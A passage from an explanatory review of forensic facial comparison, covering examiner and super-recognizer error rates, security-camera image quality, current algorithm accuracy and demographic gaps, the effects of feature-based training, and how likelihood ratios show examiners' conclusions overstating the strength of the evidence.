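The most damaging error an examiner can make in court is to say with great confidence that two different people are the same person. In the three-month test, examiners made this error, a rating of +3, on 0.9 percent of different-person pairs. They made the opposite error, a rating of −3, on 1.8 percent of same-person pairs. *Face Recognition Accuracy* puts the upper limits of the 95 percent confidence intervals at 2.2 and 3.0 percent, respectively.

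These rates come from very few errors. Fifty-seven examiners each judged the same eight different-person pairs, making 456 judgments, so a rate of 0.009 corresponds to about four wrong +3 ratings. The other rate corresponds to about twelve of 684. If one misleading pair caused all four of the examiners' errors, the rate would be 7 percent for that pair and zero for the other seven. Eight pairs are too few to show how often such pairs turn up in casework.

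The rate also does not tell a court how often a +3 is wrong, because that depends on how many of the cases involve different people. Suppose an examiner gives +3 to 30 percent of same-person pairs, an invented figure, and to 0.9 percent of different-person pairs:

| 1,000 pairs | Correct +3 ratings | Wrong +3 ratings | Share of +3 ratings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 same-person, 500 different-person | 150 | 4.5 | 3% |
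| 100 same-person, 900 different-person | 30 | 8.1 | 21% |

The examiner is equally skilled in both rows. Someone who reviews long candidate lists, where nearly every face belongs to the wrong person, works in conditions closer to those in the second row.

Examiners avoid confident errors partly by making fewer confident judgments. All groups of forensic professionals, including fingerprint examiners, used the most confident ratings, +3 and −3, less often than students and super-recognizers did. Hahn and colleagues found that super-recognizers also tended to avoid the scale's midpoint, 0, while examiners used the whole range. In both groups, people who gave more confident ratings tended to be more accurate.

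Hahn and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and gives partial credit for ratings that are close together. The average was 0.48 between two examiners and 0.26 between two super-recognizers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.48 is fair and 0.26 is low. Two examiners who each sort the pairs well may still tell a jury different things about how strongly the images support an opinion.

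### The European proficiency test

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) runs a yearly test for face comparison practitioners. Towler and colleagues gave the 2018 edition to several other groups too. It contained thirteen same-person pairs and seven different-person pairs, meant to resemble casework with good images. Answers were given on an eleven-point scale from −5 to +5. Practitioners had two months to complete the test and could follow their normal procedures.

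| Group | Participants | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 19 | 0.974 |
| Forensic examiners, answering alone | 16 | 0.910 |
| Super-recognizers | 37 | 0.880 |
| Open-source neural networks | 10 | 0.876 |
| Novices | 106 | 0.762 |

This study selected super-recognizers much more strictly. Most came from an online screening of 1,600 people, of whom 24 scored at least two standard deviations above average on three separate tests and took part. The differences between examiners, super-recognizers and networks were still not statistically significant. Together with the three-month study, this is fairly good evidence that the best untrained people are about as accurate as examiners.

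Super-recognizers are also much faster than examiners. Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the whole test, or about 26 minutes per pair, while super-recognizers reported 1.1 hours, or just over three minutes per pair. An agency with thousands of pairs to check could get through far more of them with super-recognizers, at about the same AUC.

It would have to accept a different pattern of errors, though. In nearly a third of their errors, super-recognizers rated two different people +4 or +5, which examiners never did. Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 9.1 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for super-recognizers, and did so more often on the pairs that super-recognizers tended to get wrong. Super-recognizers in the police leaned even further toward "same person" than those from the general public, so police work does not by itself make people cautious.

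The sixteen examiners made no confident false matches, but with seven different-person pairs each, they had only 112 chances to make one. Even if each judgment were independent, zero errors in 112 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6 percent, a range that includes the 0.9 percent from the three-month study.

The laboratories' score is the closest of these figures to the accuracy of a finished forensic opinion, since a second examiner normally checks the first one's work. Teams had two to seven members, and the researchers do not know how the teams reached their answers. When the researchers averaged the independent ratings of two or three experts, accuracy was similarly high, so the benefit may come simply from having several judgments.

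The disagreement Towler and colleagues found between people and networks comes from the different-person pairs. People and networks ranked same-person pairs somewhat alike, with an average correlation of 0.27. For different-person pairs the correlation was −0.19, so strangers who looked more alike to people tended to get lower similarity scores from the networks. But that result rests on only seven pairs, so a few odd ones could have produced it.

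### Security camera images

Both studies with twenty pairs used good photographs, but many criminal cases start with a frame from a camera near the ceiling. Bacci, Davimes and colleagues (2021) tested the FISWG feature list on a South African database that includes such images in *Forensic facial comparison*. In *Prioritising quality*, Bacci, Briers and Steyn (2024) combined the results of 400 comparisons from this series of tests, each involving one target image and ten standard photographs of possible matches.

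| Target image | Comparisons | Correct | False match | Missed match | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 75 | 74 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eye-level security camera | 95 | 92 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Standard security camera | 100 | 74 | 21 | 2 | 3 |
| Analogue security camera | 130 | 33 | 2 | 85 | 10 |

Morphological analysis worked very well with photographs and eye-level cameras. With analogue cameras it mostly failed, but nearly always by missing the right person. With standard cameras it made the more dangerous error, a false match, in 21 of 100 comparisons. This may be because these images contain enough detail to suggest a likeness but not enough to rule it out.

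The 2024 study then scored every target image for quality, partly by counting how many of fifteen facial components an examiner could describe. All 130 analogue images received the lowest score, meaning they were unsuitable for morphological analysis, but the original tests had set aside only ten of them as inconclusive. An explicit quality check before the comparison would have prevented most of the missed matches, but it would also have excluded the analogue comparisons that gave the right answer.

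Camera placement mattered a great deal. The face filled about 14 percent of the image from an eye-level camera, but less than half a percent from a standard or analogue one.

The target was among the ten candidates in at least 344 of the 400 comparisons. The figures therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the right person is missing from the list, which is when an innocent person is most at risk. The 2021 study recommends using accuracy corrected for chance rather than a simple hit rate. It also recommends abandoning a type of camera if a strict analysis of its images is less accurate than a lenient one, as it was for analogue cameras.

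### Algorithms in 2026

The networks from 2015 to 2017 are useful for understanding the experiments, but they do not show what an agency can buy today. The best source for that is NIST, which continually tests algorithms that developers submit, using large collections of photographs that the developers cannot see.

The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives error rates for the best algorithms. In comparisons of two police mugshots, the best algorithm at the end of March 2026 missed one match in 500, at a threshold that falsely matched only one in a million pairs of different people. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm of early 2025 missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches. At the threshold used, about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the database returned a false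 candidate.

In NIST's tests, the error rates of face recognition algorithms have halved roughly every two years for several decades. If that pace has held since 2017, error rates on comparable photographs are now about one-twentieth of what they were then.

Some algorithms are less accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on more than 350 algorithms in March 2026. The one ranked 112th on border photographs missed about one match in 93 at the same false match rate of one in a million. The leaders also change. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's search tests.

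The algorithm's one false match in a million is not comparable with the examiners' nine confident false matches in a thousand, because the two figures come from different kinds of pairs. NIST's figure comes from enormous numbers of different-person pairs, most of which are easy to tell apart. The examiners' figure comes from eight pairs that researchers had picked because they were hard. A fair comparison requires both to judge the same pairs, as they did in 2018.

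Even so, current algorithms are very probably more accurate than most examiners on clear photographs taken from the front. About a third of examiners beat the best network of 2017 on photographs of roughly this kind, and algorithms have improved much since. The pairs that algorithms still find difficult may be difficult for people too. In slides on a search of 12 million mugshots, Patrick Grother of NIST attributes the high similarity scores between supposedly different people to twins, siblings and records that wrongly list one person under two identities, where the algorithm's match is correct.

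Poorer images cause many more errors. The best algorithm for mugshot searches misses about one person in 500 in those searches, but about one in 30 when it matches a picture from a self-service kiosk to a database of visa photographs. Kiosk images are still much better than most surveillance footage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, researchers have no large collections of surveillance images of people whose identities are known, so they cannot measure accuracy on such images nearly as precisely. The South African results give little reason to assume that examiners do well on these images when algorithms fail.

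### Differences between demographic groups

A single error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019, NIST found that algorithms' false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while missed match rates often differed by a factor of less than three. Newer, better algorithms still have a gap in false matches. Among the ten best in March 2025, the average false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35.

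In the most extreme comparison in the Federation's report, the top algorithm at the time falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Some of this difference may be noise, because narrow groups contain fewer photographs, and some may come from differences in cameras or from wrong labels. According to the report, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company said that the racial gap in practice is only about a factor of 1.5. That is one company's account of its own experience, whereas NIST tests many companies' products on the same photographs.

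When an algorithm searches a database, the chance of a false match also depends on who is in the database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) highlights a result in which East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which can explain only a small part of that gap. In another result, West African women had 19 times as many false alarms as Eastern European women, even though the database held fewer than half as many of them. If most false matches occur within a group, the chance of falsely matching two West African women was more than 19 times the chance for two Eastern European women. Large gaps are not inevitable, since NIST also points to a result in which no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

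An agency could respond by sending matches from the worst-affected groups to an examiner, but it would need to know how accurate examiners are with those faces. Twenty pairs are too few to show this, and *Face Recognition Accuracy* lists testing with faces from diverse demographic groups as future work.

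## Whether comparing feature by feature makes people more accurate

Facial examiners are more accurate than untrained people, but the cause could be talent, motivation or extra time rather than their method of comparing faces one feature at a time.

Comparing faces feature by feature might even make people less accurate, since psychologists generally think that people recognize a face as a whole. Towler, White and Kemp (2017), in *Evaluating the Feature Comparison Strategy for Forensic Face Identification*, call it a paradox that examiners learn to compare features separately.

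People seem to process familiar and unfamiliar faces differently, which partly resolves the paradox. *Feature-by-feature comparison and holistic processing in unfamiliar face matching* (Megreya, 2018) describes earlier experiments in which people who were good at matching strangers' faces upright were also good at matching them upside down. Turning a face upside down disrupts the impression of the whole much more than the separate features. Skill at matching strangers' faces did not correlate with skill at matching faces that the participants had got to know. Whole-face recognition may therefore work very well for spotting a friend in a blurred photograph but help little when comparing two strangers.

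### Better judgment or more "same" answers

A person can get more same-person pairs right by becoming better at telling faces apart, or simply by saying "same" more often. The second way also produces more false matches. Suppose someone judges 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs before and after some training (the numbers are invented):

| | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | Correct answers out of 200 | d′ |
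|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69 | 16 | 153 | 1.5 |
| After, if only more willing to say "same" | 84 | 31 | 153 | 1.5 |
| After, if better at telling faces apart | 84 | 16 | 168 | 2.0 |

A researcher who looked only at same-person pairs would report the same improvement in both cases, from 69 to 84. But in the middle row, the person misses 15 fewer matches and makes 15 more false matches, so the total number of errors is unchanged.

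The last column, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart:

d′ = z(share of same-person pairs called "same") − z(share of different-person pairs called "same")

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with the given share of the area below it. It is about 0.5 for 0.69, 1.0 for 0.84, and −1.0 for 0.16. The first row therefore gives 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5, and the last gives 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0.

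A second measure, the criterion, shows which answer the person leans toward. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed, so a positive number means a lean toward "different". In the table, it is 0.25 in the first row, −0.25 in the middle row and 0 in the last. When accuracy improves only on same-person pairs, as in the last row, the person always both discriminates better and is more willing to say "same".

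The AUC also measures discrimination because it depends only on the order of the ratings. A general tendency to favor one answer therefore cannot explain the examiners' high AUCs. Towler and colleagues also found that examiners in the European proficiency test favored neither answer.

### Rating every feature before deciding

In the 2017 experiments by Towler and colleagues, participants saw two faces above a list of eleven features: ears, jawline, chin, cheeks, face shape, eyes, mouth area, forehead, mouth, nose, and scars and blemishes. They rated how similar each feature was from 1 to 5 before deciding whether the faces showed the same person. Rating the features made untrained people more accurate on same-person pairs, but not on different-person pairs. Rating how similar the two people's personalities seemed gave no such benefit, even though it also makes people study both faces before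 they answer.

Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, note that accuracy on different-person pairs was consistently a little lower after the ratings, though not significantly, and that the improvement did not carry over to a second set of faces. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people being more willing to say "same".

Examiners also did the rating task. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021) report in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* that examiners judged 89 percent of the pairs correctly and novices 78 percent. The examiners' ratings were also much better than the novices' at predicting whether a pair showed one person or two, by 1.44 standard deviations. Examiners' ratings of ears and facial marks, such as scars and moles, were their most informative, and they also named these features as the most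 useful. Novices thought the eyes and the shape of the face were more useful.

These results show that examiners see more in the features, but they don't show that this is why examiners are accurate. An examiner may sense at a glance that two photographs show the same person, and then rate the ears as more alike because of that impression.

Fysh and Bindemann (2022), in *Understanding face matching*, offer a possible reason why rating features helps only with same-person pairs. They asked 50 students to rate how similar the outline, eyes, nose and mouth were in 40 pairs, on a seven-point scale. For same-person pairs, the average ratings for all four features were between 5.7 and 5.9, so all four supported the same answer. For different-person pairs, the averages were close to 4, the middle of the scale, and the ratings within a pair varied more. Someone who adds up similarities will therefore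 do well on same-person pairs but may misjudge two strangers who have similar noses and mouths and differ clearly only in the eyes. However, the students rated the features after judging the pairs, so the ratings may partly reflect their earlier answers.

*Facial comparison behaviour of forensic facial examiners* (Claydon, Fysh and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to examiners' own practice. The participants were all five facial examiners at a British organization, eight of its fingerprint analysts and thirty students. Everyone judged three sets of twenty difficult face pairs in the same order. They judged the first set with no time limit and the second after viewing each pair for 30 seconds. For the third, they used a shortened version of the organization's checklist, marking each of twelve features as similar, dissimilar or impossible to compare.

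| Group | No time limit | 30 seconds per pair | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 76.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Fingerprint analysts | 61.3% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Students | 60.0% | 65.3% | 65.7% |

Claydon and colleagues conclude that the checklist made the students and the fingerprint analysts more accurate, since both groups did significantly better on the third set than on the first. The improvement seems to be in discrimination, because the students' average d′ rose from 0.56 to 0.85. The students also lost a slight bias toward answering "different", but on these averages that change alone would have raised their accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

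It is much less clear that the checklist caused the improvement. Nearly all of the students' gain appeared on the second set (d′ = 0.81), when they had no checklist and only had to look for longer. Practice could also have helped, because the checklist always came last. The fingerprint analysts improved more evenly across the two steps, but neither improvement was significant by itself.

The examiners' average accuracy did not change, but some individual scores changed a lot. Two examiners fell from 85 percent on the first set to 70 and 65 percent on the third, while another rose from 75 to 95 percent. Each set had twenty pairs, so a single pair changes a score by five percentage points, and five examiners are too few to show whether the checklist helped or hurt. The checklist may also have had little effect because examiners already compare features without it.

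Claydon and colleagues also tracked eye movements. With no time limit, examiners took an average of 27 seconds over their correct decisions, fingerprint analysts 25 and students 7. The analysts were still no more accurate than the students, so looking for longer is not enough to make people more accurate. All three groups spread their attention over the face in much the same way, and any differences did not correspond to accuracy. If examiners have a special skill, it probably lies in how they interpret what they see.

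### Telling people where to look

A full checklist treats all features alike. Other researchers have tried pointing people to one or two of them. Megreya and Bindemann had sixty students in Qatar judge pairs of Arab faces, then told a third of them to concentrate on the eyebrows, a third on the eyes and a third on the ears. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues gave 121 online volunteers a lesson of about six minutes. One group learned to rely on ears and facial marks, the most informative features for examiners. A second learned to rely on the mouth and the shape of the face, the least informative ones, and a control group studied conflict resolution. The table gives overall accuracy on good photographs taken on the same day:

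| Participants | Told to use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Qatar | Eyebrows | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Students in Qatar | Eyes | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| Students in Qatar | Ears | 82.8% | 74.8% |
| Online volunteers | Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% |
| Online volunteers | Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% |
| Online volunteers | Nothing (control) | 79% | 76% |

Comparing ears improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in the other. Megreya and Bindemann suggest that this may be because cropping had altered the outline of the ears in their photographs. The useful features may also differ between sets of faces and between individual faces. In Claydon and colleagues' test, both ears of a pair were fully visible only about a quarter of the time.

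The eyebrow instruction raised discrimination (d′) from 2.37 to 3.05. Most of the benefit was on same-person pairs, where accuracy rose from 80 to 94 percent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 32 other students, accuracy rose from 68 to 86 percent on same-person pairs and hardly changed on different-person pairs. This result is close to the last row of the invented example, and the criterion moved as it does there, from 0.42 to 0.06. But all 32 students received the instruction, so their improvement could have come partly or entirely from practice.

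After the same instructions, the Qatari students were worse at discriminating between Caucasian faces, with d′ falling from 1.75 to 1.17 across the three groups. Those told to look at the eyes did especially badly on different-person pairs. Their accuracy on these fell from about 85 percent to 66 percent, so their false matches more than doubled. Their criterion moved from 0.39 to −0.13, which means they became much readier to say "same", and in an investigation this would put more innocent people under suspicion.

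The lesson on ears and facial marks had the opposite effect, reducing false matches. Accuracy on different-person pairs rose from 80 to 88 percent in the trained group and fell from 82 to 74 percent in the control group. People often get worse at different-person pairs during a long session, so part of the trained group's advantage may be that training prevented this decline.

Towler and colleagues attribute the benefit to better discrimination rather than a change in people's tendency to answer "same person" or "different people". Their evidence is decent but not conclusive. In an earlier experiment with sixty students, the lesson raised the average AUC from 0.83 to 0.88, while the other two groups hardly changed. The trained group had started lower than the controls, but its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. In the online experiment, the trained group's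 rise in d′ was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). The difference between the three groups was significant, but partly because the people who learned to use the wrong features got worse.

The volunteers also compared a good photograph with a poor one, as police often have to. The trained group again made fewer false matches, getting 90 percent of different-person pairs right instead of 81 percent. But d′ did not reliably improve, and participants overall leaned slightly more toward "different" on the second test. With poor images, the lesson may mostly have made people more cautious. An agency might welcome that if it knows that more caution also means more missed matches.

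Towler and colleagues estimate that the lesson accounts for about half of examiners' advantage over novices. They compare a 6 percent improvement from training with the 14 percent gap between the two groups in the 2017 study. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people and, for the AUC experiment, from different measures. It also assumes that examiners benefit from using ears and marks in the same way novices do. Participants took the second test immediately after the lesson, so its effect might not last.

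Merely telling people to compare features seems to achieve little. Megreya asked twenty students to match faces feature by feature, without saying which features mattered, and found no effect on their accuracy or speed. Another twenty, told to look at each face as a whole, became faster but less accurate, mainly because they made more false matches. The untrained students may already have been comparing features to some extent, which would explain why telling them to do so changed little and telling them to look at the whole face made them less accurate.

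### What training courses achieve

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven professional courses, most of them run by police, passport, border and intelligence agencies in four countries. All eleven taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but only two mentioned how often people make mistakes. The researchers then tested four of the courses by comparing each group of trainees with people who had received other training.

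| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| Half-day course in person | 204 staff at an Australian agency | None on any of three tests |
| Three-day course on examiners' methods | 32 UK police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests with good photographs, none on casework images |

The results are strong evidence that the short courses do not improve accuracy. For the online courses, the data were 33 to 111 times more likely if the training had no effect than if it improved accuracy. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more likely. About half of the staff on the half-day course had received similar training before, but the rest did not improve either.

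The three-day course introduced the feature comparison that forensic examiners use. Trainees improved on a test with good photographs taken on the same day, reaching 93 percent, and on a test in which some faces were upside down. On images like those in their own casework, they scored 72 percent after the course, compared with 71 percent for a control group of untrained students. The course was supposed to improve these casework comparisons, though poor images may not show enough detail for the method to work.

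The trainees did not become more like examiners in other ways either. Their feature ratings did not get better at separating same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and turning the faces upside down reduced their accuracy as much as it had before training.

These scores mostly measure overall accuracy on tests with about equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs. Favoring one answer would raise accuracy on one kind of pair and lower it on the other. The trainees' gains from the three-day course therefore probably came from getting better at telling the two kinds apart, unless they had strongly favored one answer at the start. Likewise, a course that only made people more cautious could appear to have no effect.

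Trainees cannot tell whether a course has worked. On the half-day course, 93 percent believed they had become more accurate. In the later experiment with online volunteers, 86 percent of those who had learned to rely on the wrong features believed the same, although their accuracy had dropped from 81 to 74 percent. So an examiner's sincere testimony that training improved their judgment is weak evidence that it did.

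Towler and colleagues do not conclude that examiners learn nothing. Examiners' training is more rigorous than any of these courses and includes long mentoring by senior colleagues and feedback on their decisions. Some earlier studies found no link between years of service and accuracy, but they tested passport officers and other reviewers, who get much less mentoring and feedback. Mentoring might well teach people which features to trust. It might also work without the feature list, since other research found that weaker performers improve after working in pairs with stronger ones.

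### Describing a face in words

People who describe a face from memory are sometimes worse at picking it out afterwards, which psychologists call verbal overshadowing. If the same happened to examiners, writing down the reasons for a judgment could make that judgment less accurate. Feature-based strategies have also done poorly in memory tests. Megreya cites a 1998 study by Berman and Cutler in which such a strategy impaired recognition.

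An examiner relies much less on memory than a witness, who has only the memory and the words used to describe it. Both photographs stay in view, so an examiner who doubts a note such as "attached lobe" can look again. Experiments in which both faces stayed visible show no sign of serious harm to accuracy. In the 2017 study, rating eleven features helped novices with same-person pairs, and the students in the study by Claydon and colleagues were at least as accurate with the checklist as without it.

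Still, these participants chose numbers or pressed keys and did not have to describe what they saw in sentences. Writing a full description might draw attention to features that are easy to name, such as a broad nose, and away from visible differences that are hard to put into words. An experiment could test this by having some people write descriptions and others tick boxes while looking at the same pairs.

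### What is known about the cause

There is fairly good evidence that comparing features helps untrained people. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues randomly assigned people to lessons, so talent and motivation are unlikely to explain why those who learned about ears and facial marks did better. But the benefit is modest, depends on choosing the right features, and is uncertain with poor images. Telling people to use the wrong features can lower their accuracy as much as telling them to use the right ones raises it.

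This evidence only partly supports the forensic protocol. The ASTM list does not rank features, while the clearest gains in the experiments came from telling people what to look at first. Experienced examiners may rank the features themselves. Hahn and colleagues, who studied in 2026 which features specialists prioritize, write that research attributes specialists' proficiency to rigorous training and experience rather than innate ability alone. That may be correct, but tests of actual training courses give it little support. None of the studies here shows that examiners would make more mistakes without the protocol.

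A randomized trial could settle the question. Researchers would test working examiners on a first set of pairs and use the scores to form groups of equal ability. One group would follow the full protocol, completing the feature list and writing down reasons. Another would give only a rating, with the same images, software, time and conclusion scale. A third could complete the list without writing reasons, which would show whether any effect came from comparing the features or from writing the reasons down. The trial would need to include surveillance images as well as good photographs, and to report false matches and missed matches separately along with the AUC.

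Experienced examiners might keep comparing features in their heads whatever their instructions. If the groups then performed equally well, the trial would show only that the paperwork doesn't help examiners who already compare features. To address this, the researchers could run a parallel trial with new recruits, randomly assigned to learn either the feature method or a program with the same amount of practice, mentoring and feedback but no feature list.

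The trial would also have to be large, because serious errors are rare. Suppose examiners without the protocol make a confident false match on 2 percent of different-person pairs, and the protocol halves this rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 2,300 judgments of different-person pairs in each group, even if every judgment were independent. With fifty examiners in a group, each would judge 46 of these pairs. If each also judged 46 same-person pairs, the 92 pairs would take about 40 hours per examiner, at the 26 minutes per pair that examiners reported in the European proficiency test.

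## Whether written reasons show how a decision was made and how strong it is

A court might want the feature list even if it doesn't improve an examiner's accuracy. The list is supposed to show how the examiner reached an opinion and to justify calling the support for that opinion weak or strong. An accurate examiner's list could fail to do either. It might leave out what persuaded the examiner, or describe features that many other faces share.

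### Deciding from a single feature

Surveys often give a poor picture of how people think, so Hahn and colleagues (2026) made specialists choose what to look at. Each trial showed the faces of two different people and a third image, fully covered, which was another photograph of one of them. Participants could uncover nine parts of the third image, one at a time: ears, eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth, cheeks, chin, forehead and neck. They then had to decide which of the two people it showed. The photographs came from the hardest items of an existing test.

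Twenty-seven specialists from US federal agencies completed 24 trials each. Fourteen chose which features to uncover. For the other thirteen, the computer set the order, using non-specialists' ratings of how similar the two people shown were on each feature. It started with the most different feature in half of the trials and with the most similar in the rest.

| Features uncovered before deciding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
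|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist chose the feature | 76% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Set order, most different first | 55% | 28% | 8% | 6% |
| Set order, most similar first | 35% | 37% | 16% | 8% |

Specialists who chose which features to uncover were correct about 95 percent of the time after seeing just one. In the trials with a set order, estimated accuracy was between 92 and 98 percent however many features people uncovered. They uncovered more when the first feature wasn't very informative, so they seem to have a fair sense of when they have seen enough.

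Specialists who could choose freely mostly relied on the ear, which accounted for 74 percent of their correct one-feature decisions. That was a good choice, because decisions based on an ear alone were right 93 percent of the time. Their other preferences were harder to justify. They rarely chose the forehead, which was about as reliable as the ear, and more often chose the nose, which was less reliable than the forehead. Across the nine features, the correlation between how often specialists chose a feature and how often it led to the right answer was only 0.24 (p = 0.53).

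That result does not show that specialists are unaware of which features work. With nine features, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and some of the accuracy figures come from very few trials, such as the chin's score of zero, which is based on three trials.

The scoring rules also encouraged people to stop early. A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong one lost 200, and every feature after the first deducted 30. Going from 90 percent sure to certain would gain 30 points on average, but the deduction for one more feature would cancel that gain, so anyone who was already 90 percent sure had no reason to continue.

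Participants knew that the hidden face belonged to one of the two people, which made the task easier in that respect than casework, where an examiner has to allow for the possibility that it belongs to someone else. Participants could look for a feature on which the two people differed, and guessing would have been right half the time. The study also had no novice group, so it cannot show that participants needed so little information because of their expertise.

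Participants had no notes or checklists either. Hahn and colleagues think this might explain why free choosers who uncovered three features were right only 77 percent of the time. They may have relied on the latest feature instead of combining all three. But the drop in accuracy was not statistically reliable, and people probably uncovered more features on the trials they found hardest.

The experiment shows how little of a face specialists need, though they may use much more when the whole face is visible. It still gives a reason to doubt that a completed feature list records how the examiner decided. If an ear was enough, the decision did not depend on most of the other features listed, and a reader cannot tell which entry mattered.

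### What people report using

For *The performance of practitioners conducting facial comparisons on images of children* (2019), Michalski, Heyer and Semmler asked 120 facial reviewers at a government agency how they made their decisions. Each had just judged 198 pairs of photographs of children. Ears were the most common answer, from 63 reviewers, followed by the nose and the eyes with 37 each. Only two mentioned the forehead. Twenty-six mentioned looking at the whole face, while others insisted they would never do so.

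Twenty-one reviewers, or 17.5 percent, said they had relied on gut feeling. The true share could be higher, because some reviewers may not have wanted to admit to it, or lower, because the question gave "gut feeling" as an example answer and may have prompted others to say it. The reviewers were also making quick decisions about children, so the figure is weak evidence about examiners preparing a case for court. But a reviewer who decides by gut feeling can fill in a feature list afterwards, and the list would look the same as one that had guided the decision.

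People can also be sincerely mistaken about what they used to make a decision. Rice, Phillips and colleagues (2013), in *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails*, used algorithms to find photographs in which the face was almost useless for identification. Participants who saw only the face did little better than chance, while those who saw everything except the face did as well as those who saw the whole person. The useful information was therefore in the body, but participants reported relying heavily on the face. They named the nose, face shape, ears, mouth and eyes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Identifying People by Their Bodies When Faces Are No Help*. Eye tracking showed that their gaze had shifted toward the body.

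Examiners may be less prone to this mistake. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2017) report in *Person recognition* that examiners and untrained people differ qualitatively in how they rely on the face and the body. The experiment still shows that someone can identify a person correctly and then give a plausible list of facial features that had little to do with the identification.

Michalski and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to check whether reviewers do what they claim. Eye tracking would show where people look, but not which observations change their minds. A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would be to alter the feature an examiner cites, for instance by replacing the ears in one photograph, and see whether the opinion changes.

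### How much a matching feature is worth

Even a completely honest list can give the wrong idea of how strong the evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures that strength:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observations if the images show one person ÷ probability of the observations if they show two people

A ratio of 1 favors neither account. The second probability depends on how common the observed features are among the other people who might be in the picture.

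Moles make a good example because researchers have measured how common they are. In *The potential of facial nevi in personal identification* (2024), Cappella, Solazzo and colleagues examined three-dimensional scans of 1,039 Italian faces and divided each face into twelve areas. They found that 51 percent of people had at least one mole in the area where moles were most common, compared with 11 percent in the area where they were rarest.

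Suppose A and B both have a mole in the same area, and that a mole would always show up in both photographs if they were of the same person. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.51, or about 2, in the area where moles are most common, and 1 ÷ 0.11, or about 9, in the area where they are rarest. An examiner might write "mole present in both images" in either case, although the second match is more than four times as strong.

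Even a ratio of 9 is far too low to identify someone. If any of 100 men could have committed a robbery, and the robber had a mole in the rarest area, about eleven of the 99 innocent men would have one there too. Without other evidence, a suspect with such a mole would have about a one in twelve chance of being the robber.

People can learn to take rarity into account. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* describes a lesson of less than six minutes that contrasted a rare feature, a large scar, with a common one, brunette hair. But an examiner also needs to know how common each feature is, and there is little data for most facial features. Cappella and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic count of moles on the face. They advise against using their own approach in practice until further studies have tested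 it, partly because frequencies may differ between populations and because ordinary photographs show less than their scans.

Combining features creates another problem. If features are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied, so a few modest matches soon produce a large number. Moles in different areas of the face are not independent, because some people have many moles and others have none. Multiplying the shares of people without a mole in each of the twelve areas gives an estimate of 1 percent for people with no facial moles, which would mean a likelihood ratio of about 100 for a mole-free face. But 86 of the 1,039 people had none, so the ratio should be about 12, and multiplying would overstate the evidence by a factor of eight. An examiner who counts a similar chin and a similar jawline as two separate reasons could overstate the evidence in the same way.

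An algorithm's score can be turned into a likelihood ratio without anyone naming or knowing the features the network used. Geradts and colleagues explain that this requires two sets of scores, one from pairs known to show the same person and one from pairs known to show different people. If scores around 0.96 were 200 times as common in the first set as in the second (an invented figure), the score for A and B would have a likelihood ratio of 200. The strength of the evidence would then come from the algorithm's test results.

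### What examiners' conclusions are worth

The same approach works for people if their ratings replace the algorithm's scores. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026) applied the approach to the three-month study, the European proficiency tests of 2018 and 2022, and two American series of tests.

For each pair of faces, they fitted a bell curve to all the examiners' ratings, on a scale from support for different people to support for the same person. They then added together the curves for all the same-person pairs and, separately, those for all the different-person pairs. A pair's likelihood ratio is the height of the combined same-person curve divided by the height of the combined different-person curve, both measured at the center of that pair's own curve.

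The highest ratio for any pair was about 27 in the three-month study, about 50 in the European tests, and 264 and 506 in the two series of American tests. On a scale from the Association of Forensic Science Providers, "strong support" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Yet 32 of 60 examiners chose the top rating, "extremely strong support", for the European pair with a ratio of 50. Across the European pairs with ratios above 1, typically three-quarters of examiners chose a rating that officially stands for a higher ratio than the calculated one.

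A simple count gives nearly the same result as the bell curves. These are the ratings that the 57 examiners in the three-month study gave:

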